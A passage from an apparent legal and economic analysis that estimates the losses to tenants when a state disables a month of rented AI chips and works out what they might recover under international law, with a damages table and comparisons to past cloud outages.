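**Replacement capacity.** Suppose customers can find substitutes for only half of the chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour in November without a long-term commitment. That is $1.18 more than they were paying, so the extra cost is 20,000 chips × $1.18 × 720 hours = $17.0 million. The two prices come from different samples, and losing 100,000 chips at once might push the replacement price up. This figure includes only the extra cost because the first figure already covers the rent on the original chips.

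**Lost data.** Suppose tenants using 5,000 chips lose 20 days of training and have no copy elsewhere. Repeating the training at $3.92 per chip-hour would cost $9.4 million (5,000 chips × 480 hours × $3.92). Data that nobody can recreate, such as a hospital's only record of past test results, cannot be priced this way.

These items total $105.3 million, but the figure depends heavily on the type of chip. At Sarı's November price of $7.99 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200, the rental value of 40,000 chips for 30 days would be about $230 million.

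**Business losses.** Published estimates of losses from recent outages vary widely. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's main American cloud region disrupted services for about 15 hours. The analytics company CyberCube estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses to American companies at $500 million to $650 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, which Parametrix estimated cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The estimates vary partly because they count different losses, since insurance usually begins to pay only after an outage has lasted several hours.

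None of these events closely resembles a month without AI chips, because they were shorter and affected far more companies. For illustration, suppose the business losses are $500 million, of which $60 million is the tenants' own lost profit and $440 million falls on their customers. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that chip rents and the prices of AI output moved in opposite directions in 2026, so a tenant that sells AI output could not use its rent to estimate its lost profit.

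### How much of it the tenants could recover

The table shows what the acting state might owe in three legal situations.

| Loss | Amount | Wrongful towards the tenants' state | Excused by necessity | No duty to that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for dead chips | $78.9m | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| Extra cost of substitutes | $17.0m | Yes, if reasonable | Uncertain | No |
| Repeating lost training | $9.4m | Yes, perhaps with a reduction for missing backups | Uncertain | No |
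| Tenants' lost profit | $60m | As far as they can prove it | Doubtful | No |
| Customers' losses | $440m | Mostly too remote | No | No |
| **Total** | **$605.3m** | **Up to about $165m** | **$0 to about $105m** | **$0** |

If the act is wrongful towards the tenants' state, that state can include its companies' losses in its claim. In the 1999 *Saiga* case, a tribunal awarded Saint Vincent reparation both for its own damage and for losses suffered by a private oil tanker. But each loss must result from the breach. If the acting state's only breach was to interfere with a ministry's servers, the tenants' state would have difficulty claiming for the losses of a games company in the same hall.

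Failure to mitigate could lower the $165 million. Suppose the tribunal finds that the tenants could reasonably have rented substitutes for another 10,000 chips. The substitutes would have cost an extra $8.5 million but saved half of the lost profit, or $30 million. The tribunal would therefore deduct the $21.5 million difference, leaving about $144 million.

If necessity excuses the act, the state that carried it out could pay anywhere from nothing to $105 million, because the duty to pay for material loss is unsettled. It is more likely to pay nothing unless the two states agree on a payment. The $105 million figure assumes that the companies' losses count at all.

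If the acting state owed the tenants' state no duty, the tenants are left with their insurance, their contracts and any voluntary payment.

The size of the business losses has little effect on these results. If they were $5.4 billion, as in the CrowdStrike estimate, the total would be about $5.5 billion, but most of the increase would fall on customers whose claims a tribunal would probably reject. The contracts have more effect on who can claim. If the operator had to refund the rent, the $78.9 million would become its loss, and its government would have to bring the claim.
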